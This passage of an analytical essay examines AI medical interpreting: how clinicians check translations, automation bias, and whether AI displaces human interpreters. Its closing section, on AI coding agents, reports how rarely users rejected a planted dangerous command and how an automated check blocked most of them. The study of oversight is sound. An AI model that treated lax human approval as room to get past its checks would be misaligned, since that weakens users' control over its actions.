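| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Fainting caused by a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
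| Painkiller causes drowsiness, so don't drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The software that estimated quality tended to rate translations too highly. It gave its top label, meaning the translation was consistent with the original, to two of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk. A doctor who sees that label has less reason to worry than one who sees no label.

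Back-translation can hide an error if the software turns an English word into the wrong Chinese word and then turns that word back into the original English. This may be why most doctors missed the problem with the advice about ibuprofen and aspirin. A good Chinese sentence can also come back as clumsy English. Doctors with back-translations judged the adequate translations less accurately than the other group did, probably because they rejected more of them.

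The quality estimate scores better overall, but back-translation looks better for deciding when to call a human interpreter. A clinician who rejects a good translation loses a few minutes on a call, while one who accepts the wrong antibiotic dose could put the patient back in hospital. The doctors still preferred the quality estimate, rating their confidence in using it at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for Google Translate in the group that saw back-translations. That group may have learned from Google's English how bad its translations could be.

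### Checks in a live conversation

Later work supports back-translation, at least for text. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) had 73 people who spoke only English each judge 20 Spanish translations that they might share with a neighbour, using one of four aids. Back-translations, written explanations from a language model, and a table of questions and answers for comparing the two versions all improved their decisions, but highlighting suspected errors did not. The table worked best, and participants found it the least tiring.

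All of these people had a sentence in front of them and time to read it. In a live conversation, checking takes time from the visit. Chao and colleagues' consultations averaged about 122 exchanges, so spending three seconds reading a back-translation after each one would add about six minutes. That is in addition to the delay for the translation itself, which averaged 9.7 seconds per message with LingualAI. A clinician who skips an interpreter to avoid a three-minute wait is unlikely to keep checking for long.

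Back-translation also helps only the speaker, because only the speaker knows what they meant. A nurse who asks about chest pain can read the English that comes back, but the patient's answer is back-translated into Spanish, so the patient has to check it. A patient who is in pain or cannot read probably won't, even though the nurse will act on the answer.

False alarms are also a problem, because errors are much rarer in practice than in the experiments. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study of Google Translate in which 2% of Spanish sentences in discharge instructions risked clinically significant harm. Suppose a check flags nine in ten of these sentences but also flags one in five of the others. It would flag about 21 of every 100 sentences, and fewer than 2 of those flags would be justified. After looking into many false alarms, a nurse may well start ignoring the flags.

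Kokorelias and colleagues recommend teach-back, in which the clinician asks the patient to repeat an instruction in their own words. This checks both the translation and the patient's understanding. If the patient with the headache tablets answers that he takes them on mornings when he has no headache, the doctor will notice. The AI could garble his answer too, but that would usually produce a second mismatch rather than hide the first. Teach-back helps less when the doctor is taking a history and needs to know what the patient meant. In that case, the doctor can repeat the patient's answer and ask whether it is right.

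### Doctors given wrong advice

Much more research looks at diagnosis, where doctors often follow wrong advice from AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in its suggestions for half the doctors, chosen at random. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted it, and those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The 20 hours of training were therefore not enough to protect them, though the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

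Faulty AI output can make clinicians much less accurate. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and pictures explaining its reasoning gave no significant protection. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence was not related to whether the software was right.

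Experience in the subject protects against wrong AI suggestions better than explanations do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small randomised simulation in breast imaging, residents with more clinical training were much less prone to automation bias.

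Doctors use some judgment when an AI advises them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when a source seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues built the AI themselves and did not assign the convincing sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. But the drop is large, and it suggests that a wrong answer is most dangerous when it comes with apparent proof.

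### From diagnosis to interpreting

Doctors are probably worse at catching wrong translations than wrong diagnoses. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had their own answers to compare with the AI's, and the radiologists could look at the mammogram. A doctor listening to an AI interpreter has no independent version of what the patient said. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. A translation is very hard to verify for a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language.

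Clinical experience also helps less. A cardiologist with thirty years in practice knows which symptoms go together but understands no more Burmese than a medical student does. To protect the patient, the clinician would need to know the language, and a clinician who knew it well enough would not need the AI.

There are also reasons to expect better results. Unlike an AI diagnosis, which is a conclusion, a translated remark is part of a conversation, and the next remark may contradict it. Doctors will catch some errors through clinical knowledge alone, such as a reference to the index finger of a kidney. In another of Chao and colleagues' examples, Google Translate translated a patient's complaint of a heavy, foggy head as a swollen head. A doctor who saw that the patient's head was a normal size would probably ask again.

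Clinicians will probably catch errors that produce nonsense or contradict what they can see. They will tend to miss errors that turn one plausible symptom into another, such as translating "pressure in the chest" as "discomfort". These errors can change what the clinician does next, but they fit the rest of the conversation, so the clinician has no reason to ask again.

The size of the effect in a live interpreted conversation is harder to predict. The mammogram experiment used wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 images, far more than a good Spanish system would produce, and rarer errors might be even easier to miss. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have used written cases. That study gave doctors spoken AI suggestions during simulated visits and still found a sign of overreliance, so the problem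 probably isn't confined to text. A closer test would plant a few errors in an AI interpreter's output during simulated visits, give the clinician a button to call a human interpreter, and count how often they press it.

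## Has the use of human interpreters fallen where a cheaper option arrived?

Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a week who need an interpreter. Of these, 40 have a professional, 35 have an ad hoc interpreter and 25 have nobody. The clinic then buys an AI service and uses it for 50 of the patients: 10 who would have had a professional, 25 who would have had an ad hoc interpreter and 15 who would have had nobody. Use of professionals falls by a quarter, from 40 to 30, yet 40 of the 50 patients who get the AI would not have had a professional. Both figures are correct, and an interpreters' union could publish the first while the company selling the AI publishes the second.

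The handoff rate would not settle the argument. Another clinic, B, could have started with the same mix of patients as this one, clinic A, but used AI mostly for encounters that professional interpreters would otherwise have handled.

| Who interpreted before | Encounters before AI | Taken by AI at clinic A | Taken by AI at clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Ad hoc interpreter | 35 | 25 | 15 |
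| Nobody | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

If each clinic hands off 5 of its 50 AI encounters, both report a handoff rate of 10%. But professionals now take part in 35 encounters a week at clinic A and only 15 at clinic B.

To interpret a handoff rate, we also need to know what share of the AI's encounters used to have a professional interpreter. At clinic A that share is 20%, so a handoff rate above 20% would mean professionals took part in more encounters than before the AI came. At clinic B the rate would have to be above 60%.

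Hospitals could estimate this share from records many of them already keep. If the number of patients who need interpreting stays the same and nothing else changes, the fall in direct calls to professional interpreters equals the number of encounters in which AI replaced one. Dividing that number by the total encounters in the AI's log gives the share, which is 10 out of 50 at clinic A.

### A Spanish course and a phrase app

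As of December 2026, no hospital or seller appears to have published this calculation for an AI interpreter. The closest evidence comes from two studies of older alternatives, and their results support opposite conclusions.

In *Teaching Spanish to pediatric emergency physicians* (Mazor and colleagues, 2002), nine doctors at a US children's emergency department took a ten-week medical Spanish course that met for two hours a week. Tests with mock patients confirmed that their Spanish had improved. Professional interpreters were just as available after the course, but the doctors called them less often. According to Gutman and colleagues, the share of visits with a professional interpreter fell from 55% to 29%.

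Only 85 families took part before the course and 58 after it, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Even if the earlier figure of 55% is exact, the later one could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 46%. The study also had no comparison group, and doctors who spend twenty hours learning Spanish presumably want to use it.

After the course, the odds that families strongly agreed that the doctor listened, was respectful, made them feel comfortable and was concerned about their child roughly doubled or tripled, depending on the statement. But none of the four statements is about whether the doctor and the family understood each other correctly. A parent may like a doctor who tries to speak Spanish and still go home with the wrong dose. A hospital that judged the course by its satisfaction scores would have called it a success and had no reason to look at the interpreter calls.

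Narang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *The use of a mobile application to increase access to interpreters*, studied 65 clinicians at the urgent care centre of a New York cancer hospital. They got an app with pre-translated phrases and a button that connected them to a phone interpreter. Gutman and colleagues report that calls rose from 0.15 to 0.26 per visit, but that the increase did not last. Even at the higher rate, at least 74% of visits had no call.

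The study's abstract reports that average calls rose from 4.3 before the app to 12.8 during the intervention, then fell to 5.7 afterwards. The average number of calls roughly tripled during the intervention, but calls per visit rose by only about three-quarters, so the centre may have seen or recorded more patients who needed an interpreter during the study. Narang and colleagues describe the 5.7 as continued use, although most of the increase had disappeared. Li, Ramirez and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias in *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (2026), partly because it was small and gave little detail about its patients and setting.

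The two results are compatible because the Spanish course and the app changed different things. The course made doctors better at managing alone but didn't make interpreters easier to reach. The app did make them easier to reach, and it was a poor replacement for one. A doctor can use a pre-translated phrase to ask a patient where it hurts, but the app can't translate an unexpected answer, so pressing the button for an interpreter is the obvious next step.

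| What staff got | How well they could manage without a professional | Route to a professional | Use of professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish course | Much better, in Spanish | Unchanged | Down from 55% to 29% of visits |
| Phrase app with a phone button | Slightly better | Shorter | Up from 0.15 to 0.26 calls per visit, then down again |
| AI interpreter with a handoff button | Much better, in many languages | Shorter | No published figures |

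An AI interpreter with a handoff button makes it faster to call a human interpreter, but it also gives the clinician a better fallback than a relative. The earlier model of a clinician's decision gives a rough idea of how these two effects compare. With a relative interpreting and a call that took 8 minutes, the clinician called whenever the harm at stake was worth more than 100 minutes. With an AI that the clinician believes fails 4% of the time, a call would have to take just 2 minutes to keep that threshold at 100. If a call takes 3 minutes, the threshold rises to 150, and the clinician stops calling when the harm is worth between 100 and 150 minutes. A faster button can therefore cancel out the effect of a better fallback, but calling has to be about four times as fast as before.

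The Spanish course probably understates how easily a clinician using an AI interpreter could miss a misunderstanding. The nine doctors knew how little Spanish they had learned and could tell when they were no longer following a conversation. A clinician using an AI interpreter doesn't get that warning, because the English always comes in complete sentences.

### When clinicians turn to translation apps

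A year before the experiment with Chinese discharge instructions, Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022) interviewed 20 US doctors, nurses and midwives for *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings*. Fifteen worked in family medicine or in obstetrics and gynaecology. They preferred a professional interpreter when they could reach one, had enough time and thought the conversation was important. Otherwise, some used Google Translate.

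Most of the clinicians used the app as a last resort. One family doctor used it "out of sheer desperation" at six in the morning, after 15 minutes on hold for an interpreter in a rare language. Another typed messages back and forth with a Russian-speaking patient on a Sunday when no interpreter was available. In these cases the app did not replace an interpreter. But a nephrologist said that calling an interpreter was not worth the time for one or two short questions, which suggests that convenience mattered too.

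The interviews don't make clear how common such conversations were. The paper reports that 19 of the 20 clinicians used Google Translate to check words in a language they partly knew, but later that only a handful had used translation systems before. The lower count may include only clinicians who had used them for whole conversations. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) appears to draw on the same interviews. It quotes a surgeon who used the app only for Spanish, because the surgeon could tell whether the Spanish was right.

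The clinicians said they chose between the app and an interpreter based on the stakes, but they seem to have judged the stakes mainly by legal liability. They called an interpreter for consent to surgery, which they considered high-stakes, but considered taking a patient's history low-stakes because they were less likely to be held responsible for a misunderstanding. Yet a patient is most likely to mention chest pain while giving a history. History-taking is also where professional interpreters could lose the most work.

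Fear of liability may also have kept the clinicians from using the app more. "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate," the nephrologist said about consent. Several said they would trust a translation tool more if a hospital board or medical society had tested and endorsed it. A hospital that buys an AI interpreter comes close to giving that endorsement. So clinicians would probably use a hospital's own AI in place of a professional more readily than the interviews suggest, because translation software was worse at the time and had no official standing.

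More recent interviews found a similar pattern. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* (2025), 22 clinicians and 20 caregivers said that people mainly used AI to fill gaps in professional services. They used it for written messages, and for speech in emergencies when no interpreter was immediately available. But they also used it when phone or video interpreting was poor. In those cases AI displaced a professional who was already on the line, though a patient who can't hear the interpreter may not lose much.

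### Widespread apps and a flat trend

*Healthcare providers’ use and acceptance of translation technologies in multilingual healthcare settings* (2026), a survey in Germany and Romania, found that 82.8% of respondents had used Google Translate, including 93.2% of nursing staff. Fewer than 3% had used a specialised medical translation tool. These figures count anyone who has ever used the tools, so they don't measure how often respondents use them.

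Li and colleagues combined studies of emergency departments in English-speaking countries and found that professional interpreters took part in 29% of encounters with patients who needed interpreting. The rate showed no clear trend between 1997 and 2025. If free apps had displaced many professionals, it should have fallen as smartphones spread.

This is weak evidence against displacement. Rates differed so much between departments that Li and colleagues would expect a new study to find anything from 0% to 79%, so a moderate fall could easily go unnoticed. Only five of the 32 studies come from the 2020s. Hospitals may also have made interpreters easier to reach over the same years, which would have hidden some displacement. The search for studies ended in May 2025, before most of the AI services now on sale had reached many hospitals. Li and colleagues also say that researchers have yet to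 test AI for live interpreting in emergency care.

Managers' stated intentions suggest that how far AI replaces human interpreters will depend heavily on waiting times. Boostlingo's *Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI* (2026) gives further results from the company's survey of 123 people, run with Fierce Healthcare. For routine, lower-risk conversations, only one in five would use AI immediately, but about three in four would consider it if no human interpreter was available within five minutes.

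Boostlingo warns that the survey is not representative, and hospital managers may say they would wait longer for a human interpreter than a nurse on a ward actually would. Still, the answers imply that hospitals would use AI only when the wait for a human exceeded five minutes. Spanish speakers would then usually get a human interpreter, even though AI works best in Spanish. Haitian Creole speakers, who often wait longer, would get AI if it covered their language.

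### Documents in California

Providers in California say that AI supplements their interpreters. Haynes describes six organisations there and concludes that AI is reshaping interpreters' roles without replacing them. But her case studies are almost entirely about written translation, and none describes an AI interpreting a live consultation. Asian Health Services in Oakland uses AI for forms and outreach material but uses only human interpreters. The Health Plan of San Joaquin does not use AI interpreting either, and Aliados Health was still writing its rules.

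Children's Hospital Los Angeles has gone furthest. Its interpreters also translate discharge instructions, which used to take up to two hours each and limited them to about four a day. They now correct drafts by Jaide, an AI translation service, in five to ten minutes. A professional still reviews every document, so a count of documents would show no displacement, but the professional's time has fallen by more than 90% for documents that used to take two hours.

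An interpreter who handles four discharges a day could save up to seven hours. The hospital says this frees interpreters for more complex cases. If they spend the time with patients, AI will have increased the amount of live interpreting done by professionals. A hospital short of money could instead employ fewer interpreters. Asian Health Services expects budget cuts and says it wants AI to help its staff do more while protecting their jobs. Haynes doesn't report how much live interpreting staff at either organisation did before and after AI was introduced.

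At Contra Costa Health, a human must check any AI output that goes directly to patients, but clinicians have some discretion in emergencies. If no interpreter is available, they may use AI to share a test result or treatment instructions. An exception like this limits AI to encounters that would otherwise have had an ad hoc interpreter or none, as long as clinicians try to reach a professional first.

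Claims that AI only supplements interpreters are also hard to reconcile with claims that it saves money. *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication* (2024) attributes part of the interest in translation apps to a wish to cut the cost of interpreting. A hospital can only save on interpreters it was paying for. At clinic A, the AI saves money in the 10 encounters it takes from professionals and adds a cost in the other 40, apart from any staff time it frees. If AI replaced nobody, the interpreting bill would go up. A seller that promises to cut a hospital's interpreting bill by half is therefore promising to displace interpreters.

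### The Monash trial and the missing counts

A larger test of live AI interpreting began in Australia in 2026. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Monash Health, a public health network in south-east Melbourne, is developing and testing a real-time translation tool with the AI company Heidi. The tool will initially cover ten common languages, and staff are trying it in consultations and on wards. In this network, 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home.

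Professional interpreters will still be used, especially for complex or sensitive conversations. The trial is meant to find out where AI can help with day-to-day communication without replacing them. Day-to-day communication is a sensible place to start, since professionals rarely interpret short everyday exchanges.

Monash has published no results yet. The announcement mentions safety, privacy and better understanding between patients and clinicians, but not whether the trial will count interpreter bookings. Without that count, the trial could show that the tool works well but not whether staff stopped booking interpreters.

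The missing figures would not be hard to collect. If encounters were independent, about 360 before the AI was introduced and 360 after would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the use of professional interpreters from 40% to 30%. Encounters with the same clinician tend to be similar, so a real study would need several times as many, but a large hospital would have enough within a few months. It would be better still to introduce the AI on some wards first and compare them with wards that don't have it yet, because the number of patients who need interpreting can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

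Even Julie Mills of Boostlingo, which sells AI interpreting, recommends something similar. She told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals should decide before a pilot how to measure its success, and collect data before and after it. Sellers must already have many of these figures, since Heldenberg can say which reason for a handoff is the most common.

Sellers may not want to publish a handoff rate, because a high rate suggests that the AI often fails and a low one could mean that staff have stopped checking. Haynes recommends that contracts with California's Medi-Cal plans require reports on how much the plans use AI, in which languages and with what incidents. Those reports would show how fast AI interpreting was growing, but they would also have to include calls to professional interpreters to show what it was replacing.

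Interpreting companies' accounts can't fill the gap, because revenue and billed minutes depend on prices and market share as well as on AI.

### A lower standard, or better than nobody?

Lopez Vera argues that using AI routinely in place of qualified interpreters would normalise a lower standard of care for patients who prefer a language other than English. She argues that AI gives no sign when it fails, and that its errors are most common in languages with little training data, so the patients who already have the worst access would get the worst interpreting. In her view, if clinicians treat AI as equivalent to a professional, hospitals will come to regard machine interpreting as good enough for these patients, while English speakers still talk directly to their doctors.

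Her paper is a viewpoint and contains no data on whether this has happened. She also says she is not asking whether AI is better than no interpreting at all. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC, 2025), which speaks for the profession, raised a similar worry in comments for the US Commission on Civil Rights, warning that AI can look like an appealing "quick fix" when no interpreter is available for a language or at a particular time.

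The usual reply is that most of these patients would not have had a professional interpreter anyway. Li and colleagues estimate that emergency departments used one for only 16% of adults who needed interpreting, even after excluding patients who declined or saw a doctor who spoke their language. The lowest figure comes from *Interpretation Services in a Canadian Emergency Department* (2022), which found that staff at one hospital used the phone interpreting line in 118 of 37,500 eligible encounters. An AI interpreter could have replaced the phone line in at most those 118 encounters, and might have helped in some of the other 37,382.

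When no interpreter comes, care may stop. In *Developing Digital Facilitation of Assessments in the Absence of an Interpreter* (2018), allied health staff, such as physiotherapists and dietitians, completed only 20 of 40 assessments without an interpreter. They most often blamed the language barrier for the incomplete ones. Of the 30 who rated their confidence that the patient had understood them, 17 had none. In a very small German survey, *Digital Translation Platform (Translatly) to Overcome Communication Barriers in Clinical Care* (2025), nine of ten respondents used no formal translation service.

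Some patients can't use a professional interpreter even where the hospital has plenty. A family doctor told Mehandru and colleagues about a Russian-speaking woman diagnosed with HIV during pregnancy. She was so afraid of anyone finding out that the doctor could not bring in an interpreter, and so could not explain the drugs she was given during the birth or why her baby needed treatment. Another of the doctor's patients spoke Marshallese, for which the clinic had no interpreter, so they mimed and drew pictures. AI might have helped the Russian speaker a great deal if she had trusted that her diagnosis would stay private. Lopez Vera points out that many systems send speech to outside servers, where patients have little control over it. For Marshallese, the software may not exist or may be very poor.

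How accurate the AI has to be depends on whom it replaces. The earlier model used illustrative rates of 2% for a serious misunderstanding with a professional interpreter and 10% without one. At those rates, the 50 encounters that the AI took over at clinic A would previously have produced 4.2 serious misunderstandings (10 × 2% + 40 × 10%), so the AI reduces the number if its own rate is below 8.4%. The 50 encounters at clinic B would have produced only 2.6, so the AI's rate there has to be below 5.2%. An AI with a 7% rate would make patients safer overall at clinic A but less safe at clinic B.

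The software has to meet the same standard in every language, but it performs better in some than in others. When Feinberg and colleagues tested Google Translate, it did far worse in Burmese than in Spanish. A hospital could therefore gain from AI in one language and lose in another, even if AI displaced human interpreters in the same way in both.

Lopez Vera accepts that AI can help when no professional is available and that carefully limited use may be worth exploring in languages such as Spanish, and few of her critics would want a machine to take over consent for surgery. The two sides disagree mainly about patients for whom a professional was available but nobody called one. Suppose a nurse with a working interpreter phone at the bedside uses AI to explain a new pill, and would otherwise have used gestures. The AI is added help compared with the gestures, but it has also taken the place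 of the professional the nurse should have called.

In Australia, the online magazine InSight+ (2026) reports that clinicians with free access to interpreters are far more likely to use them, and argues that neither relatives nor AI can replace a professional when access is difficult. If better access would bring in a professional, comparing AI with no interpreter overstates the benefit of AI. At one US hospital in Gutman and colleagues' review, changes to booking and language records raised the share of diabetes patients with a professional interpreter from 19% to 83%. But few hospitals have achieved a similar increase, and the flat trend in emergency departments gives little reason to expect that the rest soon will.

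Clinicians had come to treat getting by without an interpreter as normal long before AI interpreters arrived, so the standard that Lopez Vera wants to protect was mostly not followed. Her argument still has some force, because a hospital that puts an AI interpreter on every tablet is telling staff that using it is acceptable, which hospitals never did with gestures. The hospital may then feel less pressure to recruit interpreters or fix a slow phone line.

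If she is right, displacement will grow over time. A hospital might start out like clinic A, with AI mostly replacing relatives and gestures, and become more like clinic B as staff get used to the tablet and managers stop replacing interpreters who leave. A count taken in the first three months would look reassuring but miss most of the change.

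## What happens in other services where calling an expert is optional?

There are no published counts from AI interpreting, so the nearest evidence comes from other services where people choose whether to involve an expert. Hospital emergency teams, customer service chatbots, AI coding agents and breast screening all have usable figures. Calling a hospital emergency team involves no automation, so those figures show how often staff skip an expert when their only alternative is to manage by themselves.

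### Rapid response teams

A rapid response team is a small group of intensive care staff that a ward can call when a patient is getting worse. Ward staff follow written criteria for when to call. At the university hospital in Bern, one abnormal reading is enough, such as a pulse above 140 or an oxygen saturation below 90%, and staff can also call simply because they are worried. Nurses deciding whether to call an interpreter rarely have such clear instructions.

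The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce a medical emergency team or to continue as before. Hospitals with the new team made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But staff had called the team for only 30% of patients who met the criteria for calling it and later went to intensive care. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.31 per 1,000 with the team and 5.86 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial covered only the first six months, so some staff may still have been getting used to the team.

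More than a decade later, the figures were much the same. In *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients*, Considine, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) analysed 10,383 daily chart audits from 36 wards at four Australian hospitals in 2016 and 2017. In 273 audits the readings met the criteria for calling the emergency team, and staff called it in 87 (31.9%). In 2,403 audits the readings met milder criteria, which required a call to the ward's own doctors and senior nurses, and staff made that call in 26.3%.

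The nurses probably knew when to call, because their charts were colour-coded to show which response a reading required. Half the wards also had facilitators for six months, who worked on whatever was stopping staff from calling. The facilitators made no significant difference, much like the reminders about interpreters in Bern and at the Mayo Clinic.

When patients' readings met the emergency criteria, staff called the intensive care team for 40% of those whose records set limits on treatment, but for only 27% of the rest. These figures don't support the explanation that staff failed to call because they were sparing dying patients a team they didn't want.

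Whether staff called depended heavily on the type of abnormal reading. Under the milder criteria, they made a call in 68% of audits with a high temperature, 13% with low oxygen and 7% with reduced consciousness. Not calling may sometimes have been sensible, since low oxygen can be normal for a patient with chronic lung disease. Nurses also acted on their own, for example by adjusting a patient's oxygen or giving prescribed medicines. They recorded at least one such step in 63.7% of the audits that met the emergency criteria, whether or not anyone called the team.

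Staff who don't call an expert are not always making a mistake. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, studied a respiratory unit in Nottingham, England, where a score of 5 or more on routine readings is supposed to prompt an urgent medical review. Outside office hours, only 586 of 8,971 high scores (6.5%) led to one. However, there were about 12 high scores per admission, so one review could cover several. Experienced nurses also filtered the alerts, and many patients already had a treatment plan.

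Of the reviews that took place, 57.6% changed the patient's treatment. The share was 38% when the score was exactly 5 and higher when it was below 5, where staff had asked for a review that the rule didn't require. The nurses' worries seem to have been a better reason to call than a borderline score. In hospital, 24.4% of patients who had at least one review died, against 7.3% of those who had none, which suggests that staff were picking out the sicker patients.

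Other studies report fewer failures because they leave out patients for whom nobody ever called the team. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found that staff at a Portuguese hospital had failed to follow the calling criteria in 22.1% of 285 cases where the team eventually came. Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues (2025), in *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation*, found that 49.9% of 3,214 patients in Bern had already met the criteria in the 24 hours before the call. Interpreter call records likewise leave out patients for whom nobody called an interpreter. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*, a 2024 study, cites a range of 10% to 50% for failure to escalate, well below the roughly 70% in the two Australian studies.

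Calling late may increase the risk of death. In Bern, each hour between the first abnormal reading and the call was associated with 3% higher odds of death within 30 days, which compounds to about 34% over ten hours. But staff may have been slower to call for patients they didn't expect to save, which would produce the same pattern even if the delay did no harm.

Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, asked six nurses at an Ontario hospital what made them hesitate to call for help. The nurses feared that colleagues would judge them for calling about something they could have managed. They didn't want to disturb a team that might be busy with someone sicker, and they found it hard to overrule a patient's own doctors. Some also disliked the commotion, since each call went out over the loudspeaker to the whole hospital. They usually tried what they could themselves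 before calling. Nurses found it easier to call again if the team had reassured them after an earlier call.

Six volunteers can't show how common these worries are, and three of them knew that the interviewer worked on the team they were discussing. Still, clinicians deciding whether to call an interpreter also worry about burdening colleagues and try to manage alone. The other reasons for hesitating should matter less in interpreting, because calls to interpreters aren't announced over a loudspeaker and doctors don't take them as a comment on their competence.

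### Klarna's chatbot

In customer service, it is usually the customer who asks for the expert. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched an AI assistant built with OpenAI in February 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant was handling two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, which Klarna said was equal to the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its finances by $40 million.

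The remaining third of chats could include customers who asked the bot for a person, customers whom the bot passed on by itself, and customers who never dealt with the bot. One-third would be the handoff rate only if every chat had started with the bot.

The bot's share of chats is also larger than its share of the work. More than a year later, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna still outsourced work to "a few thousand" human agents. If there were 2,000 of them, the bot's equivalent of 700 agents would be only about a quarter of the total. The comparison is rough because agents may also answer phones and email, but it suggests that the bot mostly took the quick questions. Similarly, AI could take most of a hospital's interpreted encounters but a much smaller share of the minutes.

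It is hard to tell from Klarna's accounts how much the assistant saved. The company spent $287 million on customer service and operations in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to figures that Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, took from its share prospectus. Spending fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant launched, and by $37 million in 2024, the year it launched. Something else was already reducing costs in 2023 and may have continued to do so in 2024.

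A company that judges a chatbot by how many staff it replaces has a reason to make human agents hard to reach, because each handoff reduces the saving. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, came close to admitting this in May 2025, when he said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025). An observer told the trade publication CX Dive that customers had increasingly complained about impersonal exchanges and limited access to human help. Siemiatkowski promised that "there will be always a human if you want".

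The change was smaller than it sounded. Klarna still left most vacancies unfilled and made an exception only for freelance customer service agents. It hoped these remote freelancers would eventually replace its outsourced agents, so the total number of people answering customers might not rise. The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) quotes the finance chief, Niclas Neglen, as saying that AI was "definitely not just a cost play" and would improve the company's services. These reports don't show whether a larger share of chats reached a person after the change.

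Klarna still found out about the problem because its customers noticed it. Someone waiting for a refund knows whether it has arrived, and can complain or shop elsewhere. A patient who hears the wrong dose in fluent Spanish has no reason to complain until the medicine makes her ill, and even then she may not blame the interpreting. A hospital that made its human interpreters hard to reach would probably get less warning than Klarna did.

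### AI coding agents

Software developers increasingly use AI agents that write code and run commands. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so users were both the customers and the experts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people's supervision of an AI agent changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

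Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each step beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interruptions partly support this. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to correct the agent or supply technical information it lacked. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

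The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed, pointing out that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They interrupt only about 9% of turns. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That looks more like a decline in supervision, though the agent's improvement may have justified it.

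The gap between new and experienced users may also have causes other than experience. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to start about five a day. People who used the agent that much may have trusted it more from the start, and they probably gave it harder tasks. Anthropic also notes that the default settings steered beginners towards approving each action, so some of the shift may just be people changing a setting they disliked.

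Having fewer approvals matters less if they caught little, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests they caught very little. Users approved 97% of the requests to run a command. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task until the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

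An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having a person review everything the check allowed would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic made the check the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

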